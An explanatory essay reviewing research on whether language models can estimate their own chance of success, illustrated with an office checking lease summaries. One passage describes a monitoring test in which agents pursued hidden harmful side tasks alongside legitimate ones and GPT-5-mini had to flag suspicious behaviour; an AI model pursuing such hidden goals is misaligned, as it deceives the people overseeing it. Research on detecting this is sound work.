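Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did very well on LifeEval. But difficulty is easy to see on LifeEval, because a guess is obviously less likely to be within one year than within 20, and there is no such clue when a lease is missing an amendment. Even on LifeEval, the models as a whole were far too confident on the hardest questions. Their confidence averaged 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%.

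The tasks on which a model is well calibrated can also differ between studies. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Its ECE was 0.10 on TruthfulQA, 0.41 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on GSM8K. GPT-4 had been best calibrated on TriviaQA and worst on TruthfulQA.

Answer format probably explains much of the reversal. Steyvers and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA with two answer options, while GPT-4 had to write its own answers. On GSM8K, the model had to answer with an integer, apparently with no room for working. Its confidence mostly stayed between 0.85 and 0.95, so an ECE of 0.75 implies that it got fewer than a quarter of the problems right. It would surely have solved more if it could have written out its working. An office therefore can't assume that a published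 ECE for "TriviaQA" or "legal questions" applies to its own prompt.

The models in these two studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may make smaller errors, since Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated.

### What a thousand graded answers buy

If asking is not enough, an evaluator can train a model to estimate its own correctness. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) investigated how many graded answers this takes. They started with small open models and a 57-subject exam with the answer options removed. Prompting alone gave poorly calibrated confidence, and more capable models were no better calibrated.

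The researchers then collected about 20,000 of a model's answers to other benchmarks, graded as right or wrong, and trained the model to predict the grades. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the methods that needed no training, and worked almost as well as training on all 20,000. Calibration and discrimination kept improving with more answers, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

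With a thousand graded answers from its own task, the office would not need this training to estimate R(T). If 90% were correct, counting them would give the rate to within about two percentage points. Training is more useful for deciding which individual outputs to check, or for estimating reliability on one task when the graded answers come from another.

Some of the benefit transferred to new kinds of questions. The trained models did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects, even though the training data contained almost none. Training on multiple-choice questions also helped with open questions, although less than training on open questions helped with multiple-choice ones.

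Kapoor and colleagues also tested what models learned from the training. In one experiment, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so a model could learn only which kinds of question tend to go wrong. Its predictions were surprisingly good, but clearly worse than those of a model trained on the real answers. In another experiment, a Mistral model predicted which of LLaMA-2's answers were correct better than LLaMA-2 did. A model may therefore have no special advantage in judging its own answers, and the office could reasonably use a different model to judge them.

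Steyvers and colleagues tested transfer to legal and medical questions. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the model repeated its most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state that percentage as its confidence. On new questions from the three sets it had trained on, the ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.08. A second kind of training had the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The ECEs on sets that it had not trained on were:

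| Question set | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The increases on TruthfulQA were not statistically significant. Training on both tasks more than halved the error on legal questions, but average confidence could still differ from the success rate by 15 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 98% one, and those two rates lead to opposite checking policies.

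### Agreement among samples

Repeated sampling also gives a measure of confidence without requiring the model to state one. If 19 of 20 runs on a lease give the same notice period, the answer seems more trustworthy than if only eight do. This agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time, as the one that ignores amendments does.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, wanted a score that would show which questions to pass to a person. They sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini, each with a stated confidence, and compared 39 ways of turning these into a single score. The best was an overall confidence in the majority answer, with an AUROC of 0.804, or 0.809 after they fitted the scores to graded answers. Measures based on agreement among the answers alone reached only about 0.69 to 0.73, so the stated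 confidences added information.

The 0.809 may overstate how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones within a task. It pools eight sets of questions, on which GPT-5-mini's accuracy ranged from 19% to 87% in the study's main test. As with the pooled leases, a score can rank many right answers above wrong ones just by being higher on the easy sets. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the figure comes from 191 questions or 1,586.

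On three of the sets, the model had to read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decide whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini was right on 76.8% of these 306 items, but no score had an AUROC above 0.523. A sample of this size leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the scores may have been slightly useful, but their AUROCs were not close to 0.8. The evidence about agreement is weaker, because the researchers had the separate answers for only 30 of the 306 items.

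On these items, the agreement score had an ECE of 0.255. After the researchers fitted a curve from scores to graded results, the ECE fell to 0.052 but the AUROC was still 0.514, much like the flat score in the lease example. The fitted scores averaged close to the success rate only because the fitting used outcomes from which that rate could already be calculated.

A confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones on only some questions also limits what an office can gain by sending doubtful cases to a person. Across all the question sets, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. The best rule for passing questions to people based on confidence raised this to 69.3%, but the study was too small to tell whether the improvement was real. The people were not experts, and only 8.9% of the questions were ones they got right and the model got wrong. A lawyer checking repair summaries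 might catch many more errors, provided that the faulty summaries have low enough confidence scores to be sent to her.

The way the records were labeled may explain some of the failure to detect deception. In the records of agents' work, each agent had a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one, and a record counted as deceptive only if the agent completed both. If an agent tried the harmful task but failed, its record counted as innocent. GPT-5-mini was therefore scored as wrong if it noticed such an attempt and confidently called it suspicious.

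## Asking a model whether it will succeed before it tries

P(True) and the other scores described so far apply to an answer that already exists. If the model instead forecast its chance of success before starting, the office could send leases with low forecasts straight to a lawyer. It could also estimate R(T) for a whole folder of leases by averaging the forecasts, without paying for any summaries.

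### The best possible forecast

A perfect confidence score assigned after a run is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A forecast made before the run can't match that when runs on the same case turn out differently. If the model gets the repair summary right on 60% of its runs on a lease, nothing known beforehand shows which runs will succeed, so the best forecast for each run is 0.6, the case's success rate r(x).

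This is the reason for the floor under the Brier score mentioned earlier. A forecast of s has a squared error of (1 − s)² if the run succeeds and s² if it fails. On a case with success rate r, the expected score is

r(1 − s)² + (1 − r)s² = (s − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first term on the right is zero when s = r, and the second doesn't depend on the forecast. The lowest possible expected Brier score for a task is therefore the average of r(x)(1 − r(x)) over its cases. When r is 0.6 in every case, this minimum is 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

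Two models with the same R(T) can have different floors. The model that always misreads amended leases has a floor of 0, because a forecaster who knew about the amendments could predict every run correctly. The rival, which has a 90% chance of success on every lease, has a floor of 0.09, and the best forecast for it is 0.9 every time. That forecast equals R(T), but it doesn't help anyone choose which leases to send to a lawyer.

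Discrimination is limited for the same reason. If r(x) is 0.9 on half the leases and 0.5 on the other half, a forecaster who knows both rates has an AUROC of about 0.74 when scored against one outcome per lease. A mediocre AUROC may therefore reflect an inconsistent model rather than a poor forecast.

### Training a model to predict its success rate

Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to produce P(IK), the probability of getting a question right, as follows:

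1. The model answers each training question 30 times at a temperature of 1.
2. If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the question goes into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
3. The researchers attach an extra output, called a value head, which gives one number p at the end of the question. They then train the head and the rest of the model to predict the labels.

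The training penalty for this question is −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 20/30. The model therefore learns to predict the share of correct answers, which is an estimate of r(x).

One footnote in the paper gives the example of asking a model for any composite number from 1 to 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even though it doesn't know what a composite number is. That is a problem when studying what a model knows, but 0.75 is still a useful estimate of how often it will succeed.

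The more important test is whether P(IK) works on tasks outside the training data. The researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, missing words (Lambada) and Python functions. Neither version's training included GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
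|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For the AUROC, a question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right. Using 30 answers removes most of the luck in any single run, so the ceiling described above hardly applies.

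After training on trivia, the model could rank arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities didn't accurately predict how many it would solve. On Lambada, its probabilities were uniformly low, and their Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the score from always predicting 50%. An office that averaged those forecasts would have badly underestimated how often the model would succeed. The remedy was to train on outcomes from Lambada itself, which an office can't do for its own task if it has no outcomes.

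GSM8K is closer to the office's situation because all the training came from other tasks. The additional training raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, but it also changed the model from mostly underconfident on these problems to overconfident. Someone who knew only that P(IK) is unreliable on new tasks wouldn't know whether to adjust its average up or down. The GSM8K Brier scores make the forecasts look better than they are, because the model failed most of the problems and low forecasts could easily score well.

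P(IK) changes with what is in the prompt. It was 18% for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Hints for mathematics problems also raised it, even misleading ones, though good hints raised it more. A notice clause that a later amendment has replaced is a similarly misleading hint.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

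A model could forecast its success fairly well just by recognising hard questions, without any information about its own abilities. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right.

| Trivia questions | Mean forecast from model A | Mean forecast from model B |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 0.463 | 0.409 |
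| B right, A wrong | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. These questions are the hardest test of self-knowledge because the two models agree on most others. Still, the small gap suggests that P(IK) mostly measures how hard a question is for models in general.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to forecast the other's results as well as its own. Only B forecast its own results better than the other model did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), while the two were equally good at forecasting A's (0.863 for both). As with judging finished answers, the office might get nearly as good a forecast from a different model.

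This matters most when a model has an unusual weakness. If most models can handle amended leases and the office's model can't, a forecast that reflects general difficulty will be too high for those leases.

### Comparing forecasts with success rates

Yang and colleagues call a forecast capability-calibrated when it equals r(x) on each question. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. The flat score of 0.8 in the lease example would be capability-calibrated only if every case had a success rate of 80%. They measure error as the average of (s − r)² over the questions, which excludes the run-to-run variance.

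Using their 100 answers per question to estimate r(x), they tested several kinds of forecast for their three open models on seven sets of questions. Each forecast used the question alone:

- The model states the probability that it can answer the question.
- The model says whether it can answer, yes or no, and the evaluator reads the probability it assigns to "yes".
- A linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to graded answers, predicts r(x) from the model's internal activity as it finishes reading the question.

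For the first two, they also tried isotonic regression, which uses graded answers to fit a rising curve from forecasts to success rates.

The table gives the error of stated probabilities for two of the models. Yang and colleagues compared every method with a random number between 0 and 1. This is a weak baseline, because always guessing 0.5 has an error exactly 1/12 lower. The last column gives the error of that constant guess, calculated from their random baseline.

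| Question set | gpt-oss-20b, stated | Qwen3-8B, stated | Qwen3-8B, stated and fitted | Qwen3-8B, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.231 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.195 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.058 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.197 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| GPQA (difficult exam questions) | 0.107 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
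| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.120 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.203 |
| SimpleQA (harder facts) | 0.189 | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.228 |

The probabilities stated by Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct were each worse than a constant 0.5 on four of the seven sets, while those from gpt-oss-20b were better than 0.5 on all seven. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it may have worked out an answer before stating its probability, in which case the probability partly reflected an attempt it had already made.

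The random baseline can also be used to calculate the unavoidable error in forecasting single answers. A random number's expected squared error against a success rate r is 1/3 − r(1 − r), so subtracting the baseline from 1/3 gives the average of r(1 − r). For Qwen3-8B this average is about 0.02 on GSM8K and 0.12 on GPQA. Even a forecaster that knew every success rate exactly would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.12 against single answers on GPQA.

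These errors limit how far an average forecast can be from R(T). The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

|average forecast − R(T)| ≤ √(average of (s − r)²)

when both averages cover the same cases. For gpt-oss-20b, the square root is about 14 percentage points on MATH-500 and 43 on SimpleQA. The real differences may be much smaller if high forecasts on some questions offset low ones on others. On SimpleQA, though, fitting a curve to graded answers cut Qwen3-8B's error from 0.467 to 0.027. Most of the error was therefore systematic, and averaging more questions would not have removed it.

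The probe was the best method for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on most sets, and it takes less computing than generating one piece of text. On MATH-500, its forecasts were about as close to r(x) as the result of running the model once and grading the answer:

| Model | Error of the probe | Error of one graded run |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.047 | 0.054 |
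| gpt-oss-20b | 0.022 | 0.024 |

A forecast can therefore be as informative as an outcome for a single question, but it's usually less informative for a whole task. Luck affects each graded run independently, so its effects mostly cancel over 500 questions, while the probe may overestimate the chance of success on hundreds of them at once. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't provide.

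### Forecasts on coding tasks

Most of the models above are small. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested larger commercial ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. In the prompt, the researchers told the model not to solve the task and asked for the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that it would solve it in a single attempt. They also warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". They ran the attempts separately.

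Every model overestimated its success rate. The study measures overconfidence as the average forecast minus the share of tasks solved, which is the error an office would make if it used the average forecast as its estimate of R(T). Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Most models ranked tasks better than chance, but most Claude models were worse at this than several GPT and Llama models.

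Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off for this experiment. With it on, a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning and then reported a confidence that was no longer a forecast. Turning it off makes the experiment cleaner but less like everyday use, since an office would probably leave reasoning on.

Another of their experiments avoided the problem by using longer tasks, which a model can't finish by reasoning alone. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. A tool call is one action, such as running a command or some Python code. After each call, the model estimated the chance that it would eventually fix the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

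These forecasts should improve as a run proceeds. Before the first step, the best forecast is r(x), but each step removes some of the uncertainty. If runs that find the faulty file succeed 90% of the time and other runs succeed 30% of the time, a forecaster who knows whether this run found the file can make a better forecast than before. If a forecaster used the information from each step properly, their expected Brier score would never rise.

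Most of the models didn't improve like this. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Just four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

The Sonnet models' discrimination rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence first rose quickly on the issues they went on to fix, which helped separate those issues from the rest. It then rose slowly on the other issues too, and the gap closed. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when they reflected on the finished work. Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination.

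Some of the apparent overconfidence probably comes from the benchmark. OpenAI's audit found that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems have serious flaws, many of which can cause a correct fix to fail the tests. A model that is rightly confident in such a fix will look overconfident. But this can't explain why confidence rose during the runs, because the tests stayed the same.

### Learning from earlier results

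A model that has just failed several times has evidence that its forecasts are too high. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models use such evidence by offering them nine contracts, one after another. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost the model $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and was told the result. Everything that had happened so far stayed in the prompt.

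The researchers chose 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They arranged these in sequences of nine, using all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They gave the two newest models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, slightly different tasks to keep the same balance.

A contract earns $1 if the model succeeds and loses $1 if it fails, so with a chance p of success, accepting it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model therefore maximizes its average profit by accepting whenever p is above 50%. Half the tasks are solvable, so accepting everything earns nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster earns $0.50 per contract offered. Leaving out tasks that only some models could solve makes forecasting easier than in ordinary work.

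All the models were still overconfident on the ninth contract, even though they were prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that had accepted the first eight contracts would have had about four failures, so counting its results would have given a forecast near 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Opus 4, a larger Claude model, did worse than every Sonnet.

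The models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, so these gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. To see how accepting fewer can raise earnings, imagine a model that gives a 95% chance of success to every task it can solve and 80% to every task it can't. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but if it accepts every task it rates above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it accepts only those it rates above 90%, it earns the maximum, although its average forecast is still far too high. An office could choose such a cutoff too, but it would need some known outcomes to set it.

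The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated probabilities, once the researchers accounted for risk aversion. The models therefore made poor decisions mainly because their forecasts were too high. Reasoning was turned off, as in the first experiment, so models that can reason before bidding might do better.

### People and models on the same task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to forecast their results on a whole batch of tasks, which is closer to R(T) than a forecast for one case. In one of their studies, 164 people tried to identify 20 quick sketches, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the same exercise 30 times. Both the people and the chatbots first practised on five sketches and learned the right answers. They then forecast how many of the next 20 they would get right, and afterwards estimated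 how many they had got right.

| | Forecast | Correct | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People estimated their scores more accurately after doing the task than before it, but both chatbots became less accurate. The average size of people's errors fell from 2.95 sketches before the task to 2.36 afterwards, while ChatGPT-4's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. An office therefore can't assume that a model will judge its work more accurately after doing it.

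For Gemini, counting successes on the five practice sketches would probably have given a much better estimate than the model's own forecast. At its success rate of about 5%, Gemini would fail all five nearly four times out of five. Someone who started out thinking every success rate equally likely and then saw five failures would estimate a rate of 1/7, or about three sketches in 20, whereas Gemini forecast ten. For ChatGPT-4, the forecast was the better estimate, because scaling up the result of five sketches would typically miss by three or four in 20, more than twice the forecast's actual error. The office could find out whether a model's forecast was better than counting only by grading some of its outputs.

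A model can accurately estimate how many of its answers in a batch are right without being able to tell which ones. In another of the studies, Gemini predicted nine Academy Award winners on each of 15 runs. It got 6.13 right on average and estimated 6.13, but its confidence in individual predictions had an AUROC of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. All 15 runs concerned the same nine awards, so the exact match may be partly luck. On the sketches, its confidence in individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.74, though its estimate for the batch was far off. That AUROC is uncertain because Gemini made so few correct guesses.

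These chatbots date from 2024, and people used them through the ordinary chat window. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Oppenheimer, who suggests that a chatbot might do better with "thousands or millions of trials". P(IK) training provides something like that, and it produced good calibration on trivia but not on the tasks missing from its training data.

### Giving the model a report card

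Putting a summary of past results in the prompt also gives a model experience, and takes fewer resources. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models, from 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters. Before answering a question, each model predicted whether a judge model would rate its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The aim was to let a small model on a phone pass hard questions to a larger one.

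Without help, the smaller models usually predicted their own success no better than guessing. Reasoning models often did better, which seems to conflict with what Barkan and colleagues found on longer tasks. The difference may be that these were single questions, and a reasoning model could work towards an answer before predicting its grade.

The report card described five sets of questions and gave the model's most common grade on each, with a further breakdown by subject for one set. Its effect on the share of correct predictions varied enormously:

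| Model | Medical questions | Factual questions | Competition mathematics | Scientific code | Average over all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 points | +27 | −15 | −43 | −10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +28 | +12 | +91 | +90 | +55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22 | −5 | −22 | +3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +59 | +67 | −3 | +38 | +37 |
| GPT OSS 120B | +4 | +18 | +5 | +18 | +8 |

There is reason for some caution about the most dramatic figures. The mathematics set, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, and Ashley and colleagues tested the report card on a quarter of each set, which is about eight problems here. They measured the unaided predictions on the other three quarters, so the two figures being compared come from different questions. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models under test, and they suspect it wasn't good enough to grade the scientific code.

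The four smallest models were also trained on past grades instead of being shown a card. Llama 3.2 1B gained an average of 52 points, but the smallest, MobileLLM, lost 2.

A model's prediction accuracy can rise a lot even if the model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If the judge rates 80% of a model's repair summaries "great", the model can reach 80% accuracy by copying "great" from the card every time. Like the flat confidence score, identical predictions don't help anyone choose which summaries to check. Whoever wrote the card must also have collected grades for the same kind of work, and could have estimated the success rate by counting them. Every set of questions in the test had its own entry on the card, so the gains don't show how well a model would predict its grades on a task that the card leaves out.

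## Estimating from unlabelled runs and from results on other tasks

An office with no grades for its repair summaries can still run the model on hundreds of leases and study the outputs. It may also have grades from earlier leases or from other kinds of work. Several methods use the ungraded outputs, the existing grades, or both to estimate how well a model will do. Most depend on an assumption about the new work that only outcomes from that work could confirm.

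### Counting outputs above a cutoff

Average confidence is a bad estimate of the success rate when a model's scores are too high or too low across the board. Garg and colleagues built a method, average thresholded confidence, that only counts how many scores fall above a cutoff. It needs graded outputs from a source, such as last year's leases, and ungraded outputs from a target, such as this year's:

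1. Suppose the model got 90 of 100 notice periods right last year, so its error rate was 10%.
2. The office finds the score that 10% of last year's outputs fell below, say 0.82.
3. It runs the model on 400 of this year's leases. If 328 of the outputs score 0.82 or more, the estimated success rate is 328 / 400 = 82%.

The outputs below the cutoff don't have to be the wrong ones. Some correct outputs will score below it and some wrong ones above it, and the error in the estimate is the difference between the two:

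share above the cutoff − share correct = share wrong but above − share correct but below

Last year the two shares on the right were equal because the office chose the cutoff to make them equal. This year's estimate is exact if they are still equal, and too high if wrong outputs with high scores are now the larger group. In the lease-law example, the new statute would leave every score unchanged, so the estimate would still be 90% even though only 40% of the summaries were good.

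Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and actual accuracy, after temperature scaling on the source data.

| Test data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17 pictures, subgroups seen in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
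| LIVING-17 pictures, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| NONLIVING-26 pictures, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an office that takes on a new type of lease. In these rows, the classifier learned each broad class from some subgroups and was then tested on others, as if it had learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognise different ones. Thresholded confidence was still better than average confidence, but its average error ranged from 7 to 18 points across four such sets.

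The method also provably works in a simple artificial problem where the only change is how often a misleading clue points to the right label. If the range of the reliable clue narrows as well, the estimate becomes too high.

These classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, and each one assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. A repair summary has no such probability, so the office would have to use a substitute such as P(True). These experiments don't show how well that would work.

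### Agreement between runs

Another approach, which needs no confidence scores, estimates a classifier's error rate from how often two versions of it disagree. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order in which it sees the examples, so training it twice on the same data gives two slightly different classifiers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that on several standard image datasets, the share of new images on which the two disagree is close to the error rate of either one.

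This is surprising because two classifiers that each get 10% of images wrong could disagree on between 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, and 20%, if they never get the same image wrong. When both had trained on the same images, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the classifiers, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose the classifiers are used to determine who must repair the roof under a lease, and for one group of leases 80% of them output "tenant" and 20% output "landlord". If they are calibrated together, "tenant" is correct for 80% of those leases.

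- A randomly chosen classifier is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.
- Two randomly chosen classifiers agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

If "tenant" were correct for only half of those leases, the classifiers would still agree 68% of the time but be right 50% of the time.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that classifiers will be calibrated on new data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate for all but three combinations of training and test style. The same estimator was less accurate in tests by Garg and colleagues, where it was off by 6 points on the natural changes to ImageNet, 18 on Amazon reviews and 24 on handwritten digits.

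With a language model, repeated runs can replace repeatedly trained classifiers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's runs as a stand-in for the probability that its answer is correct, and agreement tracked correctness over 36 combinations of model and dataset. The method records whether pairs of answers match, pools these results across many questions and fits a rising curve to them, so it needs few runs per question. Similarly, the office could run its model twice on each of 500 leases and count how often the two notice periods match.

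But this method learns to predict agreement, so any difference between agreement and accuracy carries over into its estimates. For the model that ignores amendments, agreement between runs would give an estimated success rate of 100%, when the real rate is 90%.

### Different models, same mistakes

The office might hope to avoid this problem by comparing two different models. Suppose both have error rate e. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability w, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability a. The models disagree when exactly one is right or when both are wrong in different ways, so

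disagreement rate = 2e(1 − w) + ew(1 − a) = e × (2 − w(1 + a))

If e is 20% and a is 0.6, the disagreement rate is about 30% when w is 0.3, 20% when w is 0.625, and 11% when w is 0.9. The disagreement rate matches the error rate only in the middle case, and the office can't tell which case applies without outcomes.

The value of 0.6 comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

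Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 points more often than other pairs, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement. An office that compares two of the best models is therefore using a pair especially likely to share mistakes.

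Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same error, and better models will be marked wrong in this way more often. Kim and colleagues' figures don't separate mistakes in the key from real shared errors, but a wrong key can't explain why the office's model and its rival might both miss an amendment.

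Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of them, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

Treating agreement as an outcome can also make a confidence score worse. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) looks up a model's similar past attempts and their outcomes before producing a confidence score. When the real outcomes were replaced with labels based on the model's own majority answer, confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher on questions where that answer was wrong. Grades from a separate judge model worked almost as well as real outcomes, although the judge had no answer key and disagreed with the correct grade on about 9% of attempts.

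Agreement still helps produce better answers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), combining several models' answers with weights estimated without any outcomes gave 72.4% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a simple majority vote. But measuring either accuracy required an answer key.

### Eight signals on 316 tasks

Like the office, Ren and colleagues asked whether a user with only unlabelled data can anticipate how well a language model will do on a whole task. They used 31 public datasets on subjects such as income, illness and taxi rides, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. They wrote out up to 1,000 rows of each dataset as text and, for each row, recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes", which they call a risk score.

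Another 285 tasks came from hiding one of the other columns and having the model predict it from the rest. If the column contained numbers, the question was whether the hidden value was above the median. Otherwise, the question was whether it was the column's most common value. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The study measures success by AUC, which is AUROC computed over pairs of one "yes" row and one "no" row. AUC measures how well the model ranks people or records, so even a perfect prediction of it wouldn't give the share of correct answers, R(T).

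| Signal | What it uses | How well it tracked AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts its own AUC | Task description | Some correlation for GPT-4o, little or none for the others |
| Model rates its skill from 1 to 5 | Task description | Same |
| Model rates its skill from 0.0 to 1.0 | Task description | Same |
| Average stated confidence | Unlabelled rows | Strong for GPT-4o, much weaker for the others |
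| Average distance of risk scores from the middle | Unlabelled rows | Less well than the spread of risk scores |
| Spread of stated confidence | Unlabelled rows | Less well than the spread of risk scores |
| Spread of risk scores | Unlabelled rows | Best for all four models |
| Average AUC on other columns | Known values in those columns | Poor for all four models |

Across the 31 original tasks, a straight-line fit of AUC against the spread (standard deviation) of risk scores accounted for 60.5% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o (R² = 0.605) and 27.0% for Llama-3.1-8B (R² = 0.270).

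GPT-4o's AUCs on these tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so predictions from the fitted line would typically miss by about 0.10. That is better than guessing the average, but a task with a predicted AUC of 0.77 could easily have an actual AUC of 0.65 or 0.90. Fitting the line also required outcomes from all 31 tasks.

Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread of a model's risk scores mainly to screen tasks. GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.72 over all 316 tasks. On the tasks where its risk scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, the average was 0.84.

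The spread is informative because a model can fail by giving every row almost the same score, which makes a useful ranking impossible. But the spread can't show whether the high scores went to the right rows. Replacing every score s with 1 − s would leave the spread unchanged but turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

The spread also depends on how common "yes" is. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. If an event happens in 5% of rows, perfect predictions have a standard deviation of only √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.22, so a cutoff of 0.4 would reject a task that the model does perfectly. For an office screening leases for a rare clause, a low spread is therefore weak evidence that the model does the task badly.

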